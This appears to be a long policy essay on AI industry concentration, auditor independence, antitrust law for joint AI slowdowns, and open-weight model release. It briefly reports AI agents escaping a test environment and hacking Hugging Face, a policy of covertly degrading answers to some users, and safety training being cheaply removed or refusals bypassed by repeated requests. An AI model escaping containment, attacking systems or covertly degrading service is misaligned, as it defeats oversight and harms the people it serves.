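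Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Industries where Fitch had a larger share may have differed from others in ways that also affected ratings. After accounting for this, the researchers found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings. The evidence from emissions tests is stronger, partly because it covers thousands of local markets instead of three agencies.

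### What this means for AI auditors

Under the White House Accord, AI companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. If auditing becomes a business, a developer could hire the firm it expected to be most lenient. Ten competing auditors might then be less strict than one. Because the public couldn't compare their reports, leniency would do little harm to an auditor's reputation.

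Having few developers makes this problem worse, even if it makes government inspection easier. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its revenue if one leaves, while an auditor with thirty loses about 3 percent.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor may help more than changing the number of auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally, each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

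A regulator could assign AI auditors in the same way and charge developers a fee to pay for them. Repeating the auditors' measurements would be harder than remeasuring smoke from a chimney. As Cotra points out, AI auditors have no settled methods yet, so two honest auditors could disagree. METR avoids part of the conflict of interest because AI companies don't pay it, though it depends on them for access.

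### Comparing the industries

This table includes the earlier evidence from aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Its last column gives the most likely effect of concentration on safety, which is uncertain in several cases.

| Industry | Can buyers see safety? | Who bears most of the harm? | Are prices fixed? | How strong is the regulator? | What did concentration do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
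| Airlines | Barely | Passengers and crew | Until 1978 | Strong | No clear effect |
| Aircraft makers | Barely | Passengers and crew | No | Strong powers, but relies on makers' staff | Left airlines few alternatives, but didn't stop Boeing from rushing |
| US nuclear power | No | Workers and neighbors | Only for regulated monopolies | Very strong | No clear benefit from monopoly |
| Generic medicines | No | Patients | No | Enforces a minimum standard | Made shortages worse when a factory failed |
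| Banks | Barely | Owners, insurers and the wider economy | Mostly no | Strong | Disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Barely | Patients | No | Strong | Slightly fewer deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Patients | Yes | Strong | Possibly more deaths, but fewer hip and knee readmissions |
| Emissions testing | Yes, but many prefer leniency | The public | Often restricted | Weak checks on individual tests | Stricter tests |
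| Credit ratings | Borrowers prefer high ratings | Investors | No | Weak in the period studied | Possibly more accurate ratings |
| Frontier AI | Everyday faults yes, rare dangers no | Users, and everyone in a catastrophe | No | Mostly new, with limited powers | Not yet known |

The most consistent pattern is that competition gives paying customers more of what they want and can see. This helped patients when hospitals couldn't compete on price, but it hurt the public when car owners wanted lenient tests. American reactors are an exception. Stoppages were expensive and the regulator was strict, so reactor owners had reasons to be careful that didn't depend on customers.

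The table can't show which of these conditions matters most, because the industries differ in too many other ways. Most of the studies also measure fairly common failures, such as heart attack deaths or small accidents, in markets with at least a few competitors. They provide little evidence about how a monopoly would affect the risk of a rare catastrophe. None of these industries offered a reward for being first as large as the one some AI developers expect.

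Different uses of AI also match different rows of the table. A programmer who wants reliable code is like a hospital patient, while someone who wants help with a cyberattack is more like the owner of a polluting car looking for a lenient inspector. Nuclear power is probably the closest comparison for loss of control, but AI has no regulator as strong as the NRC.

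## What does each view ask of antitrust law?

As long as AI has no regulator as strong as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, developers that want a common limit on how fast they develop AI may have to agree on one themselves. Antitrust law makes that risky, because it restricts agreements, mergers and other conduct that unduly limit competition. It also affects how many developers there are, since courts can block mergers and break up companies. People who think racing is the main danger tend to want more room for agreements and perhaps for mergers, while people who fear concentrated power want less room for either.

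### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal per se. A plaintiff then has to prove only that the companies made the agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

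An agreement to limit output usually belongs to the first group because it has the same effect as fixing prices. If a town's bakers all agree to bake less bread, its price will rise. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could see a joint pause the same way, as rivals agreeing not to develop and release products. The Supreme Court has been more flexible where a product can't exist without cooperation. In 1984 it used the rule of reason to judge a limit on televised college football, since teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it still struck the limit down. AI developers don't need each other to build models, so that argument would be harder for them to make.

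Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that slows down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training by six weeks, doesn't violate it. Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk grows as commitments become more binding. Under the proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but high if they sign a contract to pause. A version in which each company signs separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

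Developers are more likely to trust a slowdown that includes clear promises, monitoring and penalties, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove that the developers had an agreement.

### What courts have made of safety arguments

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court added that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Act would amount to repealing it.

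The engineers' worry about price competition was reasonable. It seems to have worsened care in English hospitals in the 1990s, when buyers couldn't see death rates. But the Court thought that Congress, not an industry or a judge, should decide when competition is too dangerous. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still ruled against the society.

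An older case shows why courts are suspicious. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented the arrangement as cooperation. They shared patents for free, but according to the government they also agreed on when to install new devices. In 1964 they told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, they did so for the 1966 models. The companies settled the case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing.

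The carmakers allegedly delayed a safety measure, whereas AI developers would be delaying the dangerous product. But a single agreement could delay both. If developers agreed on how much testing each model needs, none would have to worry about a rival testing more. Setting a minimum that anyone is free to exceed avoids this problem.

An American antitrust exemption wouldn't apply abroad. The EU applies its own competition law to agreements that affect European markets, and in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

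### The lawsuit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They argue that an agreement to go slower than competition would dictate makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

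According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply. It also cites the July letter from laboratory staff as a sign that coordination had begun earlier.

The companies did not immediately comment. Their most obvious defense is that they never made an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, a complaint has had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behavior by rivals alone isn't enough. The four leaders endorsed an idea, but their public replies didn't set a speed or a penalty. OpenAI also had its own reason to pause training in late September, because its agents had just escaped a test environment. The law also protects rivals that jointly ask the government for new rules, and that protection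 would cover at least part of the July letter.

Public statements can still be evidence of a conspiracy. In 2015, passengers accused four large US airlines of holding down the number of seats, partly by praising "capacity discipline" in public. The judge refused to dismiss the case. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million, both without admitting wrongdoing.

Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case receive triple damages. If 20 million subscribers each paid $20 a month for a year, and a slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less, they would lose $240 million. The award would be $720 million, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it. Anthropic takes in that much in just over three days at its October rate, so a startup has more to fear from such an award than the leaders do. But any company would want to avoid years of litigation in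 which the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand its internal messages.

The subscribers would also have to show which models they would have had without the agreement, and that would be difficult. By early December the case was less than three months old. Courts often take longer than that to rule on a first request to dismiss, so a decision on the merits is probably a long way off.

### Guidance from the agencies

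In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. In early 2026, they began asking the public what should replace the guidelines. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urged the agencies to keep the main themes of the old guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics argued that legal uncertainty does most of its harm by preventing collaborations from starting, and gave joint AI safety work as an example. The members of the Frontier Model Forum fit this pattern, since they haven't discussed how to counter distillation.

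The agencies could issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a safety agreement under the rule of reason. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department says whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. But reviews often take months, and neither reviews nor guidelines stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. The September lawsuit is a private case, so guidelines wouldn't have prevented it.

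The government already has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participating companies a defense against antitrust claims. It used the Act this way for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Informal encouragement doesn't give the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that claimed officials had known of and approved their scheme to raise prices. The White House Accord is therefore unlikely to protect its signatories if their regular meetings turn to limits on speed.

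### Proposals for an exemption

A law from 1984, since expanded, already encourages joint research. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that have notified the government pay only actual damages if they lose, which would be $240 million in the example above. But the law excludes agreements that restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes extending it to restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, provided they are temporary and open to review.

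In July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a more ambitious proposal, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914). It follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without violating antitrust law. The bill would protect both the exchange of information about serious AI risks and agreements to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI. The risks it covers include theft by China and three other countries, help with weapons, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

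The protection comes with conditions:

- Before starting a joint delay, the companies must tell the Justice Department which risk they want to reduce and what they plan to restrict.
- If someone sues, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial.
- The Justice Department can ask a court to stop an agreement that is likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

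The burden of proof could be heavy. Suppose three developers postpone their next models by three months because of a real danger, and each saves $1 billion on computing. An email from a finance director welcoming the savings could make it hard for them to prove that safety was almost their only purpose.

The bill is generous in other ways. Companies must give notice of a delay but don't need approval, the delay can be any length, and the notices are not made public. The clause that rules out price-fixing and market-sharing covers only the exchange of information, not joint delays. A price-fixing agreement would presumably fail the purpose test anyway, but critics of cartels would want this stated in the bill.

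Just Security published a defense of the bill by writers who had advised its sponsors' offices on it. They argue that the bill would let companies coordinate limited releases to hinder distillation, and agree to give the government more than the 30 days of early access that a recent executive order requests. A company acting alone might hesitate to offer more for fear of losing customers.

### Would an exemption shelter a cartel?

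Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would support an antitrust exemption for the leading AI companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. He may be more open to guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

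A slowdown that bound only the leading AI developers would be an odd way to protect them from competition, because it would help their followers catch up. But the leaders could save on training and face less pressure to cut prices. They could also agree on standards that newcomers would struggle to meet, as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict.

Specialists are less hostile to cooperation than these politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports anonymous opinions collected from antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that kept competitors out. Another worried that if agencies could trade competition for safety, they would soon trade it for whatever social goal was in fashion. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and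 quoted only some of them, so these opinions are only weak evidence of what specialists in general think.

Some senators nevertheless tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Gold's (2026) *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

A law that limited the pace of every developer would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but thinks it is unlikely to happen soon. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation to an exemption, and Amodei proposes such a law in his second essay.

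### Mergers and partnerships

A merger between leading developers would almost certainly face a challenge. The 2025 survey put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at 27 percent and Google's at 21 percent. At those shares, combining the two would have raised the HHI by 2 × 27 × 21, or 1,134 points, about 11 times the rise at which the agencies presume harm. The companies couldn't easily rely on safety as a defense, because the Supreme Court held in 1963 that wider social or economic benefits don't save a merger that substantially reduces competition. There is an exception for a failing company with no less harmful buyer, so an AI crash could allow some consolidation that the agencies would otherwise oppose.

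In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This would have much the same effect as a merger. Felstead points out that stopping alone would be legal, but that working out the terms with a competitor might violate Section 1.

So far, authorities have mainly examined partnerships between cloud companies and developers. A January 2025 report by FTC staff covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investors had committed more than $20 billion, and the developers had to spend much of it on computing from their investors. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and could give investors sensitive information, but they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Britain's competition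 authority decided in 2024 that it couldn't review Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic as mergers. It reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it.

The US Justice Department initially went further. After winning a case against Google's monopoly in search, it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but it dropped that request in March 2025. Private plaintiffs haven't had much success either. In *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation*, filed in October 2025, ChatGPT users alleged that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. A judge has dismissed their antitrust claim but not the whole case, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

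These partnerships might slightly reduce racing. Suppose Google's parent Alphabet owned 15 percent of Anthropic, and Google DeepMind could take $100 million of profit from Anthropic by releasing a model early. Alphabet's stake would lose $15 million in value, so the early release would be worth only $85 million to it. This would count as lower enmity in the original race model, and an antitrust lawyer would call it weaker competition. The effect is small at that level of ownership, and the stake also gives Alphabet a little more influence over two of the three leading developers.

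### Disperse, leave alone or consolidate?

Law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman are among those who want to disperse power. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they argue that AI is concentrated at several levels, from chips and cloud computing up to models, and that companies can use their power at one level to gain an advantage at another. They favor tools that governments have long used to regulate railways, banks and utilities. Structural separation could stop a cloud company from owning a model developer, and a nondiscrimination rule could require cloud companies to serve all developers on equal terms. The government could also offer computing as a public option.

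These tools would probably help new developers more than they would slow existing ones. That would make abuse of power less likely, but it could add competitors to the race. Governments could offset this by attaching safety conditions. A government that required a cloud company to serve every developer could also require it to check that large customers meet a minimum security standard.

Breaking up a single developer looks less promising. If a court split OpenAI in two, both halves would start with the same models, methods and staff culture. They would probably share hidden flaws, so the second company would add little protection against a failure of the first.

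Goldstein and Salib, who don't expect a monopoly, see less need to intervene. If they are right, price regulation would address a problem that hardly exists and could remove the profits that pay for new models. Someone who wants frontier AI development to slow down could accept their economic argument and still want to intervene.

The race models offer some support for the opposite policy of letting developers merge, but their results conflict on the step that matters most today, going from three developers to two. That step lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's baseline but raises it slightly in Polborn's example. It would be hard to justify approving a permanent merger on that evidence.

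A smaller first-mover prize could reduce racing without a merger. In Gan's baseline, halving the prize would lower the threshold that a month's delay has to meet from 8.3 to 5.8 percent for three developers, most of the way to the 5 percent threshold for two. A government might shrink the prize by taxing unusually large profits or by requiring a leader to sell access to its best models on fair terms. Someone who fears monopoly would like both ideas. But either policy would have to preserve ordinary profits, because cutting them by the same proportion as the prize would not change the threshold.

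Korinek and Vipra combine parts of these approaches. They want antitrust authorities to keep the market open to newcomers and to stop a leading developer from extending its power into the industries that use its models. They also want regulators to set standards for the best models, because competition may not make those models safe.

### Which policy follows from which worry

| Main worry | Agreements between developers | Mergers and structure |
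|---|---|---|
| Racing, with no hope of a law soon | Exempt slowdowns that outsiders can verify | Perhaps allow mergers, though the models disagree |
| Racing, with a law in reach | Replace private agreements with a rule for everyone | Little need for change |
| Abuse of power | Allow only limited exchange of safety information | Block mergers and separate clouds from developers |
| The same flaw in every model | Share incident reports | Protect developers that use different methods |
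| Theft and copying | Exempt joint defenses | Allow a merger only if it clearly improves security |
| High prices and slow innovation | Apply existing law | Apply existing law |

People in different rows can support some of the same measures. A binding law would slow the race without letting the companies set the terms privately, though people who fear government power would want courts to be able to review how officials used it. Most people across the rows should also accept a narrow exemption for sharing incident reports and signs of distillation, particularly if a neutral body collected the information, as MITRE does for airlines.

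The hardest disagreement is over private slowdowns while Congress hasn't acted. Opponents of concentrated power would find an exemption easier to accept if it expired after two years and required the companies to publish their terms. Some would still reject it because a temporary exemption is easy to renew. Supporters reply that waiting is risky. In cybersecurity, the law came 20 months after the agencies' guidance, while Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents concerned the next 12 months at most.

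## What does each view ask about open release?

Antitrust law affects how many companies compete, but a developer can spread capability much further by publishing a model's weights. People who fear concentrated power generally welcome open-weight release, while those who worry about misuse or want a slowdown generally favor limits on it.

### What a release changes

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it, study its inner workings and train it further. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI institute (AISI), describes benefits for users, who can keep their data private, pay only for computing and rely on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw.

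After an open release, the developer can't watch for misuse, ban a user, add a new safeguard or recall the model. Users can also easily remove the refusals it trained into the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama models with less than $200 of computing.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. FAR.AI broke two of them cheaply, and other researchers removed a closed model's protections through a service that lets customers adapt it. But the developer of a closed model can fix the weakness and block the attacker, while the developer of an open model can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

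### More users, few new frontier developers

Open release lets many people build on a model without increasing the number of companies that can train a frontier model. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a revised version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025). Very few of those developers could have afforded to train a leading model.

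How much open release reduces concentration depends on whether one counts companies or models. Suppose three closed developers have 40, 30 and 30 percent of a market, for an HHI of 3,400. Each then loses a fifth of its business to 20 small companies that run open-weight models. If the small companies have equal shares, the index falls to about 2,200. But if they all run the same model and one counts by model, the index falls only to about 2,600. A hidden flaw in that model could affect the customers of all 20 companies.

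Open models limit what the leaders can charge. Goldstein and Salib argue that a leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. For hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $12.50 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one online marketplace that customers switch between open and closed models as prices and capabilities change.

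It isn't clear whether this competition slows the race. If followers offer something similar within six months, being first earns less. But they also reduce the leaders' ordinary profits, and in Gan's model the race slows only if the prize for being first shrinks by a larger proportion than those profits do. A leader that will soon lose its advantage may also hurry to gain the next one.

### The case for openness

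In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. But he objects to a few companies deciding who may work at the frontier and what those people may study. His main example is an Anthropic policy that could have quietly made its model's answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the company's larger mistake was assuming it had the right to make the decision.

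He also argues that safety depends on finding errors, so more researchers should be able to look for them. Some of this work requires access to a model's weights. AISI's transparency team uses open-weight models for research that it couldn't do through a company's website. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that some major developers publish weights but put legal or technical obstacles in the way of people who test their safeguards in good faith.

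Open models also give customers bargaining power. In July 2026, a group of developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations argued in a public letter that open weights keep customers from getting locked in to one supplier. A customer with its own copy can keep using it if the developer raises prices, changes the model or goes out of business. Having its own copy would also address Judge Katsas's worry about a supplier shutting down an army's AI, but only if the open model were good enough for the job.

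Defenders can use open models in an emergency. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models hacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety group, called that overstated because attackers can change their methods within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

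In August, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued more broadly that if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off (ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026)). Meta also has a commercial reason to favor openness, because it trails the leaders and so has less to lose from cheap models than they do.

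Open models are a weaker check on power than published estimates of their lag suggest, because those estimates compare them with models that companies have released. Someone planning to abuse power would probably use the company's strongest internal model, and outsiders using open models would be further behind it.

### The case against spreading capability

Anyone who wants time to prepare for a dangerous capability needs to know how long it takes to reach open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI have both repeated their measurements:

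| What the test measured | When | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The gap between open and closed models has widened slightly in general capability, while the hacking gap measured by AISI has narrowed. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. By September, an open model had apparently come close. An American frontier developer reported that the newest open model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which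 Anthropic had restricted five months earlier.

That comparison appears in a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. The committees' chairmen conclude that a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. But five months isn't much less than six, and the estimate came from a competitor.

Tests have found few obstacles to misuse. AISI said safeguards barely interfered with its hacking tests. When DeepSeek's model refused a task, repeating the request a few times was enough to get it to comply. The US government's testing center, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. But GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick than other Chinese open models, and CAISI rated it well below the best closed American models at hacking.

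Epoch AI also tested whether Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks. Firefox's programmers publish fixes before most users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

Criminals have begun to use open models too. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It's hard to say how much the open model added, because the attacker might have been able to do the same with a closed one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes the extra risk from open models as unclear in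 general.

Open release makes a slowdown less useful. If the leaders stop training for six months but publish the weights of their best models, followers can catch up immediately and keep going. Governments would also find it harder to respond to a discovery. The US government couldn't have suspended Fable 5 if thousands of people had already downloaded its weights.

### If every developer published everything at once

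Gan concludes that if every developer immediately published all its findings about how to make AI more capable, each would slow to the pace a common rule would set. They would all share one frontier, which would advance according to the average amount of research they did.

In the ordinary race with N developers, each accepts a month's delay only if the hazard it removes by waiting alone outweighs two costs:

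V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

The terms on the right are the costs of later profits and of a smaller chance at the first-mover prize. Publishing everything changes both:

- **Nobody can get ahead.** Every finding reaches all the developers at once, so each has the same 1/N chance of winning the prize however much research it does. The second term disappears.
- **Each developer bears all the hazard that its research adds.** In the ordinary race, it gets the whole benefit of its own speed but counts only 1/N of the hazard. On a shared frontier, the same cut in research delays everyone by 1/N of a month. The hazard still falls by V/N, but the developer's cost is now only r/N.

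The condition becomes V/N ≥ r/N, or V ≥ r, so the number of developers no longer matters. With Gan's numbers, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent, as it would under a common rule. If the contest for the prize disappeared but each developer kept its own frontier, the chance would fall only to 12 percent.

The model leaves out the cost of research. Including it would probably slow developers further, since each would pay for discoveries that its rivals got for free.

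Actual open-weight releases are very different from this. A developer can publish a model's weights while keeping its training data and methods secret, and Gan's result depends on publishing the findings. He also lists three ways in which real openness falls short:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes late keeps a head start until then. With Gan's estimate of what a lead is worth, being six months ahead of two level rivals raises its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 44 percent.
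- **Private research.** If a developer can keep some discoveries to itself, it again has a reason to hurry. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which is the opposite of what the result requires.
- **Foreign rivals.** If American developers published everything and Chinese ones didn't, a Chinese developer could combine the American findings with its own and pull ahead.

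A voluntary promise to publish everything would be hard to keep, because each developer would gain by holding something back. A government could require publication, but inspectors would struggle to tell whether a company had shared every useful idea. Checking how much computing power the company used would probably be easier. The result also leaves out the harm criminals could do with what developers published.

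### Who releases what

Chinese developers lead in open weights, with Moonshot about 12 weeks ahead of Amazon by Raschka's measure. In 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019 (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), but it keeps its best models closed.

Meta has changed course twice on open release. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then kept its first Muse Spark model closed in April 2026, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* reported. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small open model that can run on a personal computer. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* cites rising costs and business customers' wish to control their models as the reasons for this return to openness.

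Meta released Muse Spark Open on October 15, three days after the stronger Muse Wonder models, which it has kept closed. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) says that the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many developers can use it for free, but its license limits commercial use. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights are open, although safety training is one of the easier protections to remove.

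The House report of November 20 looked at why American companies choose Chinese models, examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. The parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law. The House committees concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes on both price and performance.

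The chairmen fear a repeat of Huawei, which sold cheap network equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to help remove. They say Chinese developers are operating at a loss with state support, have begun to tighten their licenses, and may lose permission to offer their best models abroad.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Beijing can't switch off a copy of Qwen that already runs on an American server, so users depend on China mainly for future versions. A hidden flaw or bias is a more serious worry, because a company may not know which model is inside a product it buys.

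The report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work, requiring a list of the AI components in a product, and creating an American open-weight program (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). An American program would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could strip the safeguards from an American model just as easily.

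### Positions in between

Many people want something between full openness and none. A developer could release a model openly some months after stronger closed models come out, so that defenders could use those first. The added risk would depend mostly on what other open models could already do. Releasing an American model that is no better than the best open Chinese one gives attackers little, but the same release would add much more risk if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing their best models.

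Another approach, which Papadatos supports, is to withhold only models with dangerous abilities. In 2024, a US government agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights but recommended preparing to act as models improved. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which experts were split on banning future open models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction.

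A developer that uses such a threshold has to test the model as an attacker would use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing open models after deliberately training them to do harm. It also suggests choosing training data that makes models harder to misuse this way. For example, removing a model's refusals wouldn't reveal how to make a virus more dangerous if the model had never learned how.

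Staged access lets some people use a model before others, or gives them more of its abilities. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a general system of tiers. The developer can still withdraw access, but it also decides who gets it, which Konwinski objects to. A university group or a government institute could choose which researchers get access instead.

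Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, companies and public funders would share computing and strong models. He doesn't want "openness at all costs", and he concedes that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

Finally, developers could publish their safety research and keep their capability research private. Gan calculates what would happen if developers learned 25 percent more from each month of safety work, as they might if they shared their results. If they kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would feel safer going faster and would raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. That is still a bigger improvement than going from four developers to three in the same model.
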